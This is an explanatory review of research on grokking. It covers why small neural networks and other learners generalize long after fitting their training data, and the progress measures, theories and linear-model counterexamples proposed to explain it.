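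The gradual changes before the jump don't show that anyone could have recognized them at the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures by analyzing the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Calculating restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires knowing the five frequencies, which can differ from run to run, and Nanda and colleagues knew them only because they had the finished network.

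The objection from hindsight challenges the claim that someone could have recognized the progress at the time, but not the claims that the change was gradual and began early. Similarly, a doctor who finds a tumour might look back at last year's scan and see a faint spot in the same place. The tumour was already there and has been growing, but the scan may also show twenty other faint spots that turned out to be harmless, so a doctor who saw it last year might have had no reason to single out this one. Nanda and colleagues themselves say that they can't predict when the jump will happen.

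Recognizing progress as it happens requires a measure that doesn't depend on the finished network, and a rule, fixed in advance, for when a change in that measure counts. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a signal derived from the shape of the loss around the network's current weights. The signal counts as having started once it exceeds both ten times its initial level and a floor of 20. This rule comes from an earlier paper, so it wasn't based on the new runs. The paper also compares the path of the weights with runs that had no weight decay, and with artificial paths that took steps of the same length in random directions. Without such comparisons, it's hard to tell a sign of progress from the drift that any long training run produces.

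### Measures that need no knowledge of the task

Restricted loss only makes sense for a network that uses waves. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used a measure that works for any task with a fixed set of answers. They split each network just before its last layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer, called the readout, turns the representation into scores.

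They then sorted the representations into groups by right answer and projected them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low number means the groups were well separated before projection. Calculating it requires knowing the right answers but not the rule behind them.

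Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension was already falling before test accuracy began to rise in every combination of task and network they tried. The tasks included modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and sparse parity. Between 20% and 80% of the total drop on training examples came before the rise, as did between 5% and 50% of the drop on test examples. If a network hardly changed its representation until the jump, as one strict view of grokking holds, the critical dimension should have stayed level until then.

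At the low end, 5% is not much hidden progress. These figures also include the period when the network was still fitting its training set, so some of the early drop came before the plateau. They still rule out the strict view. A second finding helps explain why a better representation didn't improve the test score sooner. Until the jump, updates to the readout favoured the training examples over the test examples. This bias was much smaller in comparable runs without grokking.

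The critical dimension can also get worse before a late rise in test accuracy, as Chou and colleagues found when they re-examined a known example of grokking on images of handwritten digits. Both the delay and the deterioration in the representation disappeared when they used ordinary starting weights and the full training set. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network had been making hidden progress.

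### Forecasting the jump from entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to predict when a network would generalize. They looked at the layer just before the output and measured how evenly its activity varies in different directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction *k*, and there are *d* directions, the spectral entropy is

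$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k.$$

It is 1 when every direction has an equal share and 0 when one direction has everything. Calculating it doesn't require the right answers.

In ten runs, a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 generalized after an average of 14,360 steps. By then its entropy had fallen from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609. In every run, a rapid fall in entropy (more than 0.05 within five measurements) preceded generalization, by 1,020 steps on average.

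Truong and colleagues also say that entropy dropped below 0.609 before the jump in every run, which doesn't fit their data. That figure is the average entropy at the jump, where individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since entropy was falling throughout, the runs that were above 0.609 at the jump could not have dropped below it earlier.

Their forecast converts the current entropy into the number of steps still to go:

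$$\text{remaining steps} \approx 245{,}000 \times (\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}.$$

The formula predicts about 13,300 remaining steps at an entropy of 0.78 and about 4,700 at 0.70. It accounts for about half the variation in the remaining time. As a test, the formula was fitted to all the runs but one and used to predict the one left out.

They report an average error of 4.1% and an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, but both figures make the method look better than it is. The error is measured at the last step before the jump, when a forecast is no longer useful. The advance warning is counted from the first time the forecast came within 20% of the truth, which somebody following the run could not have known. They estimate a 95% interval of about 6,000 steps either way for a single run. They also repeated the experiment with five new runs, which generalized after 14,260 steps on average.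 Predicting 14,260 steps for each run, without looking at the networks, would have been within 20% for two of the five.

The formula also depends on a threshold that Truong and colleagues took from finished runs. This requires less hindsight than Nanda and colleagues needed, because one can learn the threshold from a few runs and apply it to new ones. But the threshold has to suit the task. For rearrangements of five objects, the average entropy at the jump was 0.655, and the rule for detecting a rapid fall gave advance warning in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this result to the short delays on this task, which left the rule little time to work.

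Some evidence suggests that the fall in entropy matters for generalization. When Truong and colleagues slowed the fall by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each example's own, the networks took 5,020 steps longer to generalize. When they also kept the overall size of the weights on its usual course, the delay grew to 8,304 steps. But, as they acknowledge, the mixing may disrupt training in other ways too.

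A fall in entropy doesn't guarantee that test accuracy will rise, either. Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below any of their thresholds. Its test accuracy was still close to zero after 80,000 steps. They suspect the lack of attention was the cause, but others, including Chou and colleagues, have trained networks without attention that do learn modular addition.

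### When the choice of measure decides the order of events

Some internal changes come mostly after the jump. Truong (2026), who also led the entropy study, tracked the effective rank of the embeddings in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the embeddings use. An earlier study had reported that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as they generalize, but Truong found that the effective rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after the networks generalized.

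A single measurement at the jump can therefore be badly misleading. Two of the networks had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 when they generalized, so they seemed equally complex. With further training, one stayed at about 42 and the other fell to about 12. Stopping at the jump would also have hidden the fact that the first never generalized fully. The timing of the shrinkage depended on details of the network's design. When Truong added layer normalization, a standard step that rescales a network's activity, the share of the shrinkage completed by the jump fell from 87% to 25%.

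Truong contrasts this with a measure by Sivasankar, based on Fourier waves, which reached its final level an average of about 1,700 steps before the jump. Both measures describe networks learning modular arithmetic, but Sivasankar's changes mainly before the jump, while the other keeps changing long after it. Whether internal change comes first therefore depends on which quantity is measured, and researchers who choose the quantity after seeing the results can find either order.

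Looking many times and reporting the best result creates a similar problem. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained small transformers on tables with entire rows held out, so that no method could be expected to get more than a known share of the test cells right. Across 144 runs, final accuracy never exceeded this ceiling by more than chance would allow. But when Ootani used the best accuracy from any point in a run, four runs appeared to exceed it. Ootani had tested each run about 150 times on only 30 cells, which gave it many chances of a lucky score. Researchers looking for early warnings run the same risk if they try many measures at many points and report the earliest signal.

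Ootani also cites earlier experiments in which changing how the computer handles rounding altered whether 16% to 19% of runs grokked within their budget, but hardly changed the overall success rate. It may therefore be easier to predict how many of a hundred runs will generalize than whether a particular run will.

### A checkerboard task with almost no warning

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) checked whether the measures of Nanda and colleagues and of Barak and colleagues would give advance warning on a simpler task. A network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and has to say whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). Colouring a grid of all 2,304 pairs by the right answer produces a checkerboard.

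Because the rule is so simple, they could define restricted loss directly, by keeping only a constant and the part of the network's output that matched the checkerboard. They designed this measure already knowing the solution, so it should have detected the checkerboard if it had been building up in the output during the plateau.

In four runs, restricted loss stayed close to the level of guessing for almost the whole plateau. It began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, a lead of about two measurements, since Lin and Wang measured every 25 epochs. Excluded loss kept falling and rose again only around the jump. The measures modelled on Barak and colleagues' work also showed little gradual progress during the plateau. The distance the weights had moved from their starting point levelled off early, and the checkerboard was almost absent from the last hidden layer until about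 the time of the jump.

So the same kinds of measure that change thousands of epochs before the jump in test accuracy on modular addition hardly change before it on this task. It is unclear how typical this is. Lin and Wang selected runs with long plateaus and quick rises in test accuracy, and only 105 of the 1,000 runs they screened met their conditions. This selection may favour runs in which little builds up early.

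Something in these networks changed well before the jump, but Lin and Wang had to interfere with training to find it. They took saved copies of a network from different points on the plateau, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, then returned it to its original value and trained each copy until it generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the adjustment had no consistent relation to when the copy generalized. From about epoch 5,000 in their main example, copies generalized earlier the more weight decay was raised and later the more it was lowered. At that point, test accuracy was still no better than guessing, and the undisturbed network was roughly 4,000 epochs away from reaching 90%.

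However, this pattern couldn't have served as a warning. Lin and Wang measured the effect of each change by how much earlier or later the jump came, so they could see the pattern only after the copies had generalized. They trained 3,310 copies for the main example alone.

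## Why a general solution replaces a memorized one

Lin and Wang could hasten or delay the jump in test accuracy by changing weight decay for a few hundred epochs, without adding examples or altering the task. Weight decay only shrinks weights, so its effect on a network's accuracy on unseen problems is puzzling at first.

The main explanations of grokking describe pressures that act on the network's weights at every training step and, under the right conditions, favour the rule over the memorized answers. Saying that the network "discovers" the rule suggests instead that it searches through possible rules until the right one turns up, and Barak and colleagues' results on parities had already counted against a random search.

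### Cheap and expensive ways to be right

Training continues after a network gets every training answer right. Suppose the network chooses among 113 answers and gives the right one a score 5 higher than each of the others. It then gives the right answer a probability of 57%. If the lead grows to 10, the probability rises to 99.5%, which lowers the loss even though the answer is the same. The simplest way to widen the lead is to make the weights larger.

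Weight decay pushes the other way. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training reduces as

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the training examples} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α is the strength of weight decay. The weights stop growing when a wider lead no longer makes up for the cost of larger weights.

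A network may contain two circuits that both get the training examples right, one by memorizing them and one by computing the rule. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. If the rule circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit can reduce the total loss, even though training accuracy is already perfect. Each training step makes a small change in that direction. After thousands of steps, the rule circuit determines the network's answers on unseen examples too, and test accuracy rises.

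A rule that is more efficient than memorization produces a delay only if it also develops more slowly than the memorized answers. Otherwise, the network would use it from the start. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation that represented each circuit as a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. When the rule was efficient but slow to learn, the simulation reproduced the usual grokking curves. When the rule was less efficient than memorization, the test loss never fell, and when both circuits grew at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation assumes that the rule develops slowly, so it can't explain why this happens in a real network. Varma and colleagues list that question among those they leave unsolved.

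### The critical dataset size

The efficiency of memorization depends on how much there is to memorize. A circuit that stores answers needs extra weight for nearly every new training example, whereas a circuit that adds angles already gets the new example right. To see what follows, suppose for simplicity that each stored answer adds the same amount *m* to ‖θ‖² and that the rule costs a fixed amount *G* for equally high scores. With *D* training examples, the two costs are

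$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,mD \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\alpha}{2}\,G,$$

which are equal when *D* = *G*/*m*. This is the critical dataset size. Below it memorizing is cheaper, and above it the rule is. Varma and colleagues don't assume that the cost of memorizing grows in exact proportion to *D*, only that it grows, which is enough for the two costs to cross if the table is large enough.

The strength of weight decay, α, cancels out. Stronger weight decay may speed up the replacement, but it shouldn't change which circuit is cheaper.

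To test the argument, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on so much of the addition table modulo 113 that they used almost only the trigonometric algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score as the number of examples grew, while the others did not. But the results varied a good deal between runs, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some of the networks that used the algorithm.

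### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If training favors the more efficient circuit, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues predicted this and called it ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they got every answer right, then continued training on only part of the table. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy stayed high if that part was large and fell to nearly zero if it was small, with a sharp transition between the two.

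Neural networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but here the task stayed the same, and the rule still gave the right answer for every remaining example. The strength of weight decay hardly affected where the transition occurred, as the theory predicts, and this also held for most of the nine other tasks tested.

The theory also allows, but doesn't strictly imply, another unusual result near the critical size. If the two circuits are about equally efficient, training might settle on a mixture of both, and test accuracy would rise late but stop partway. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, and at least six clearly ended that way. In other runs it was temporary. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10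 million, and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect the network first learned an inefficient version of the rule and later a more efficient one.

These results strongly support the theory because nobody had reported either phenomenon before. But they also show that a single critical size is a simplification. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples ended at 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule fell to that level only with 800 to 1,000 examples. A network's final state can therefore depend on its starting state as well as the amount of data.

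### Starting weights that are too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. They trained networks while holding that size fixed at different values. Training loss followed an L-shaped curve, high for very small weights and close to zero for all larger ones. Test loss was U-shaped, with its lowest values in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones.

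Such a network fits the training set quickly, and then the training loss gives it little reason to change. If only weight decay is left to act, the size of the weights falls exponentially from its starting value $w_0$ towards the good range at $w_c$, which it reaches after a time of

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c},$$

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving weight decay should double the wait. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the time to generalize was indeed inversely proportional to weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude.

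Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking where it doesn't normally occur. They trained a network on 1,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in a standard training set, with larger starting weights than usual, and it generalized only after a long delay. A network that judged whether film reviews were positive started with weights six times the usual size. It fitted its training set within 100 steps but didn't begin to generalize until about step 1,000, though its test accuracy rose less sharply than on arithmetic. They also removed the delay in the modular-addition transformer by making its starting weights slightly smaller and holding their overall size constant, so that training and test accuracy rose almost together. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) likewise turned grokking on and off by changing only a multiplier on the weights, and in most runs the final accuracy with and without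 grokking differed by no more than a few percentage points.

To explain why networks grok modular addition with ordinary starting weights, Liu and colleagues draw on an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), which attributed the delay to the slow formation of good representations. If the embeddings place the numbers at random, the later layers have to handle each of the roughly *p*² pairs of numbers separately. Once the embeddings put the numbers in order, pairs with the same sum give the later layers similar inputs, so those layers need to distinguish only about *p* cases. Weights that are a reasonable size for handling every pair separately are too large for this simpler task. With handwritten digits, the raw image is already a fairly good representation, so a network can do well on the test set without improving it much.

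In a simplified model of addition, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the representation strongly affected test loss but only weakly affected training loss. Training improves the representation only through its effect on training loss, so the improvement is slow.

### A late start to feature learning

Kumar and colleagues argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2024) that the network at first mostly reweights the features that its random starting weights happen to compute from its inputs, which researchers call lazy training. Later it starts to change the features themselves, which is called feature learning.

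According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026), Kumar and colleagues' explanation of grokking requires three conditions. The network's initial features must suit the task poorly, or it would generalize early. Training must change those features slowly. The training set must be large enough for the network to learn useful features eventually, but small enough for it to fit the examples without them. This third condition would explain why grokking appears only in a middle range of dataset sizes. Kumar and colleagues produced delayed generalization with plain gradient descent and no weight decay.

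Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that grokking can result when training favours one kind of solution early and another later. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, group this work with that of Kumar and colleagues. They point out that it does not explain why tasks like modular addition make networks start with lazy training, or why deeper networks often seem to need weight decay to get out of it.

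### When rounding stops the learning

Prieto and colleagues argue that training without weight decay often stops because of a rounding error. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores without changing its answers. They found that most of each update soon goes into this scaling.

The scores then grow until the differences between them are too large for the computer to handle. The software exponentiates the scores and adds up the results. Numbers in the usual 32-bit format have about seven significant digits, so adding something very small to 1 gives exactly 1. When the right answer's score is about 17 higher than every other score, the other terms no longer change the sum, and the computed loss for that example is exactly zero. The example then no longer affects the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax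 collapse, after the function that produces the probabilities.

Networks trained without weight decay on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 did no better than guessing on test data when they used the standard function. They grokked when its exponential was replaced with a function that grows more slowly. On somewhat larger training sets, networks began to generalize but stopped when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers. In a further experiment, removing the part of every update that only scales up the scores let the networks generalize with almost no delay.

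The weights of the networks with the replacement function grew substantially during grokking. Grokking therefore doesn't require the overall size of the weights to fall, even if it normally falls when networks grok under weight decay. Earlier evidence indicated that weight decay isn't necessary either. According to *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Gromov (2023) showed that two-layer networks grok modular arithmetic without weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run also used none.

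### Wrong answers and the right rule in one network

A network can learn a general solution without losing its memorized one, as Power and colleagues showed in runs where some training answers were wrong. Doshi, Das and colleagues corrupted 35% of the training answers in *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023) and looked for the two solutions inside the network.

Without weight decay, a two-layer network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test set and on the training set, which included examples labelled with wrong answers. The weights of some neurons followed regular waves, as the rule requires, while those of the others did not. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least wave-like neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers and kept its test accuracy. When they removed the most wave-like neurons first, it could no longer apply the rule but still reproduced the wrong answers.

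With weight decay, the network first grokked, fitting all the training examples and the test set. Later, its training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65% because it was now giving the correct sum for the examples whose listed answers were wrong. Almost all its neurons had become wave-like. Weight decay thus seems to matter more for removing the memorized solution than for producing the general one.

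### Runs that differ only in rounding

These accounts describe typical networks, but an individual network may not follow them, for reasons as trivial as rounding. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a small transformer (11,856 weights) on addition modulo 10. For each of 300 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), he trained it once with one processor thread and once with four. The number of threads only changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. This reversed the outcome for 49 seeds, and one network went from 80% test accuracy to 0%. The total number of successes changed little, with 74 for one thread and 81 for four. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor had a similar effect.

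Before Ootani had run enough seeds, the success rate seemed to fall from 95% to 55% when he changed the number of threads, and from 95% to 45% when he used a graphics processor. Both effects disappeared when he compared more seeds, using the same ones in each condition. Many of the best-known findings about grokking come from detailed study of one or a few networks, so they may be less general than they look.

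However, Ootani's results differ slightly from strict grokking. He counted a run as successful if its best test accuracy reached 70%, and in these runs test accuracy lagged only a little behind training accuracy. The network also had some prior training on ordinary text.

The success rate also depended heavily on weight decay. It was 20% with none, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. In a later series, Ootani trained networks of 12,000 to 50 million weights from scratch and found no decline at high weight decay. He concluded that the decline came from the earlier setup. But the later series went no higher than 0.3, so it didn't test 1.0, where success had dropped to zero. At its weakest setting, 0.01, ten of twelve networks of the smallest size succeeded, compared with one of twelve of the largest.

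### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The accounts largely explain different parts of the same process. Circuit efficiency explains why the memorized answers disappear once the rule is available, but assumes that the rule develops slowly. The feature-learning account attributes this slowness to the network starting with features that don't suit the task. Prieto and colleagues explain why, without weight decay, learning may stop before the rule has developed. Varma and colleagues regard the results in *Omnigrok* as consistent with their own account, because large starting weights can also slow the rule's development.

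The accounts conflict over whether the weights have to shrink. Under the simple form of the weight-size account, a network can't generalize until they do, which the networks with growing weights contradict. This result is less of a problem for the circuit-efficiency account, because efficiency is the scores a circuit produces for a given amount of weight, and that ratio can improve while the weights grow. But then something other than weight decay must favour the efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has a mild tendency to do this on its own, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. Measuring efficiency during runs like those of Prieto and colleagues would help settle the question.

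The two accounts also differ on what happens when training examples are removed from a network that has already grokked. Circuit efficiency predicts that the network will lose the rule if the training set falls below a certain size. The feature-learning account explains why good features arrive late, but gives no obvious reason for a network to lose them while it still fits all its examples. This loss, called ungrokking, therefore favours circuit efficiency, at least where there is weight decay. Varma and colleagues argue that semi-grokking is also a problem for the earlier representation account, on which a network generalizes perfectly once there are enough data to determine the right representation.

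Estimates of how much data a network needs to generalize also depend on how long it is trained. Liu and colleagues put the minimum for modular addition at about 25% of the addition table. Varma and colleagues trained a network on only 12% of the table (1,532 examples), and it reached 100% test accuracy after 18 million epochs.

### What the network has to go on

None of these explanations requires the network to detect that its memorized answers are a poor solution. The test examples play no part in training, so failing on them has no effect on the weights, and the memorized answers are right on the training examples. After memorization, the network changes because of the penalty on large weights, the small reduction in loss still available from higher scores for the correct answers, and the weak effect of a better representation on training loss.

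In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorizing when its training set shrinks. If it had given up its memorized answers because they failed to generalize, it should have kept the rule, which is still right for the whole table. In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, weight decay removed wrong answers because storing exceptions to the rule takes extra weight, not because the network recognized them as wrong. The same kind of pressure removes a correct rule in ungrokking.

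Even if we can explain a network's learning without a representation of how well it is doing, the network could in principle contain one. But these small networks receive two numbers and output a third, and nothing in their input carries information about their failures on the test set. A solver stuck on the chessboard puzzle can see that her placements keep failing, whereas a network on the plateau gets nearly all its training examples right, and only those examples affect its weights.

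## Delay without a new algorithm, and an algorithm without delay

The networks described so far generalize late and also end up with an identifiable algorithm, but either can happen without the other. A late jump in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network has found such an algorithm. Some very simple learners generalize late without ever changing their method, and some networks learn the trigonometric features of modular addition with little or no delay.

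### A student that only multiplies and adds

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a learner that multiplies each number in a list by a weight and adds up the results. A "teacher" of the same form, with fixed random weights, supplies the right answers. The learner, or "student", starts with its own random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce the average squared difference between its answers and the teacher's on a fixed set of random examples. The student does the same calculation throughout training. Only its weights change, and if training succeeds they end up matching the teacher's.

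The delay arises because a limited set of examples varies a lot along some directions and very little along others. If the student's weights are wrong along a direction with little variation, its answers on the training examples are hardly affected, so training is slow to correct the error. New examples vary equally in all directions, and there the same error counts in full. Levi and colleagues show that the losses at step *t* are approximately

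$$\text{training loss} \approx \text{average of } \nu e^{-4\eta\nu t}, \qquad \text{test loss} \approx \text{average of } e^{-4\eta\nu t},$$

where η is the size of the training steps, ν is the amount of variation in the training examples along a direction, and the averages run over all directions. Directions with a small ν add little to the training loss, but late in training they make up most of the test loss. Both losses fall smoothly from the first step.

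The student's answer will almost never equal the teacher's exactly, so Levi and colleagues count it as correct if its squared error is below a fixed tolerance. Suppose each example is a list of 1,000 numbers, the step size is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.001. With 10,000 training examples, their equations predict that training accuracy reaches 95% at about step 270 and test accuracy at about step 300. With 1,111 examples, the predicted steps are about 2,400 and 23,000. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the training data don't vary in some directions, so the student never learns those directions and never generalizes fully.

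### How a tolerance produces a jump

A simpler case with invented curves shows the effect of the tolerance alone. Suppose the training loss is exp(−*t*/50), the test loss is exp(−*t*/1000), and an answer counts as right once its error is below 0.001. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.908, so the training loss reaches the tolerance at about step 345 and the test loss at about step 6,908. If all test answers had the same error, test accuracy would go from 0 to 100% in a single step, even though the test loss falls by the same 0.1% at every step.

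In Levi and colleagues' model, errors differ from one example to the next and follow a bell curve, so some answers come within the tolerance early. Here are both versions for the invented test loss:

| Step | Test loss | Test accuracy if all errors are equal | Test accuracy if errors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.70 | 0% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 0% | 7% |
| 4,000 | 0.018 | 0% | 18% |
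| 6,000 | 0.0025 | 0% | 47% |
| 7,000 | 0.0009 | 100% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 0.0003 | 100% | 92% |

The rise in the last column is late but not very sudden, though it would look much steeper on the logarithmic axis that plots of grokking often use.

The invented curves simplify the model. In the model itself, the student's two losses fall at the same rate late in training, and the test loss is larger by a constant factor (about 380 with 1,111 examples).

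Levi and colleagues call grokking in this model "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". That description fits the jump, since nothing special happens to the student when its error passes the tolerance, but it fits the delay less well, because the test loss does lag behind the training loss. With the invented curves, the test loss takes twenty times as long as the training loss to reach any given tolerance. Tightening the tolerance lengthens both times. Larger starting weights have the same effect in Levi and colleagues' model, because they multiply both losses by the same factor.

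A threshold also matters in modular addition, where an answer becomes right when its score exceeds all the others. But a smooth fall in test loss combined with a threshold can't fully explain the delay there, because in Power and colleagues' division run the test loss rose until about step 100,000 before it fell, whereas the linear student's test loss falls from the start.

Levi and colleagues found that their equations also fitted a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation function, at least in the case they tried. Other networks that learn from a teacher do change their features. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) reports that entirely new features develop in a network whose teacher follows a cubic rule, and in networks that learn modular arithmetic.

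### A boundary slightly out of place

The linear student's delay depends on counting near misses as correct. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a delay in a linear learner whose answers are either right or wrong. The learner sorts points into two classes by which side of a straight line they fall on. In this setting, the best line passes through the origin.

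Training keeps reducing the loss after the line is roughly in place, and by then the loss depends mostly on the training points closest to the line. If one class has more of these points than the other, they push the line away from themselves and off the origin. The line moves back only as the learner's other weights grow, and these grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The time to generalize therefore grows exponentially with the size of the push.

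The theory quite accurately predicts the learner's offset, the constant it adds to every score. When the closest points were split about four to three between the classes, the predicted offset was 0.144 and the measured offset was about 0.14. When they were split evenly, there was no offset and no delay.

Whether the delay is visible depends on which points are tested. The points came from a square ten units wide. On test points from the whole square, accuracy reached about 100% within 100 epochs. On points within 0.01 of the true boundary, it dipped and recovered only after about 100,000 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not observe grokking in its usual form". They also trained a deep network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. Its offset behaved as predicted, but its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed near 100%. In modular addition, by contrast, the test cells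 are a random sample of the table, so the delay doesn't come from choosing borderline cases.

### Grokking outside neural networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also produced grokking in a linear model, but only under very particular conditions. They gave it two training examples and three misleading extra inputs, and set its starting weights to 0.9 on the misleading inputs and 0.0005 on the useful one. Test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up by about epoch 2,000, though it didn't always reach 100%.

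Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new example with the training examples, grokked from ordinary starting settings. Neither the Gaussian processes nor the linear model grokked once Miller and colleagues removed the penalty on complexity, which was weight decay in the linear model. They suggest that grokking is possible wherever a learner balances error against complexity.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking without such a penalty, in a learner that resembles the networks in previous sections much more closely. They used a kernel machine, which stores the training examples and answers a new problem by measuring its similarity to each of them. An ordinary kernel machine never changes how it measures similarity. Mallinar and colleagues' version, called a recursive feature machine, does so by repeating three steps:

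1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training examples.
2. Work out which changes to the input would alter the machine's answers most.
3. Transform the inputs to emphasize those directions, and start again.

They solved each fit directly, so the training loss was zero in every round. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Ten or so rounds is far fewer than a million training steps, but each round is a complete refit.

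A tolerance can't explain this jump, because the test loss was flat too. The loss also stayed flat when Mallinar and colleagues looked only at the score for the correct answer, so the other 60 scores weren't obscuring an improvement.

The features did change during those rounds. The machine stores its transformation of the inputs in a matrix, part of which links values of the first number to values of the second. Stripes gradually appeared in that part, as each entry came to depend only on the difference (or the sum) of the two numbers modulo 61. For multiplication and division, the stripes became visible only after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers in a way that turns multiplication into addition. They measured how far the matrix was from this pattern and how closely it resembled the final matrix. Both measures improved steadily while the test loss stayed flat, although computing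 either one, like computing restricted loss, requires knowing the solution that training eventually reaches.

To check that the stripes matter, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs of an ordinary kernel machine with randomly generated striped matrices. The kernel machine generalized without learning any features, and did better than the recursive feature machine, which had to learn them. So the recursive feature machine acquires features that capture the structure of the table, unlike the linear student, which keeps the same features throughout and adjusts how much each one contributes.

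It is less certain that the machine uses Fourier multiplication. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with certain striped matrices is equivalent to that algorithm, but for the proof they chose the matrices themselves, used a separate one for each possible answer, and trained on the whole table. They conjecture that the trained machine, which has a single matrix and is given only part of the table, works similarly.

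The recursive feature machine has no weight decay and doesn't use gradient descent, so explanations based on shrinking weights or efficient circuits can't cover every case of grokking. It also doesn't start with a period of lazy training, because its features improve from the beginning. These explanations may still hold for neural networks, where shrinking weights and efficient circuits could be one of several ways to produce the same learning curve.

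Threshold effects and real plateaus can occur in the same learner. When Mallinar and colleagues varied the size of the training set instead of the number of rounds, test accuracy rose fairly sharply at about 25% of the table, but test loss improved gradually. They accept that this jump with training-set size may be a "mirage", earlier researchers' term for a sudden improvement that comes from the choice of measure.

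### The same waves without the wait

Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks on inputs transformed with a random striped matrix. Using 17.5% of the table for training, these networks reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay. Networks with ordinary inputs had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs.

In that experiment, the researchers supplied much of the useful structure. *Grokking vs. Learning* tested whether networks can learn that structure on their own without a delay. It measured how strongly each neuron concentrates on a few waves in the networks where it had turned grokking on and off, all trained on 70% of the addition table modulo 113. A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally scores 0.5, and one that spreads its weights over many frequencies scores close to zero. The average was 0.43 for networks that grokked and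 0.53 for networks that learned steadily, so both kinds had neurons that mostly used a single frequency.

The two kinds of network did not always store these features in the same way. In some conditions, the networks that learned steadily could lose many more of their weights than the others and keep their accuracy. With stronger weight decay, some could lose 95% of their weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. But in these extreme cases the concentration on single frequencies fell almost tenfold, so the claim that the features are the same does not hold for them. The difference in compressibility disappeared when the networks trained on larger batches of examples.

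Networks with the same features can also use different algorithms. The clock and pizza algorithms both start from numbers on circles, and the concentration score wouldn't distinguish them. The networks whose algorithm He and colleagues worked out are better evidence that the delay is unnecessary. They were usually trained on the whole table, so there were no unseen cells on which a delay could appear.

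The second task in *Grokking vs. Learning* was to classify a simulated magnet, shown as a 16 × 16 grid of up and down arrows, as ordered or disordered. Networks that grokked and networks that didn't mostly learned to judge by how many neighbouring arrows disagree, though three of the grokked networks relied partly on which direction was more common. The neighbour-disagreement feature did not improve during the plateau, when the main change was that the weights shrank. A network that groks can therefore end up with a sensible feature without building it gradually during the plateau.

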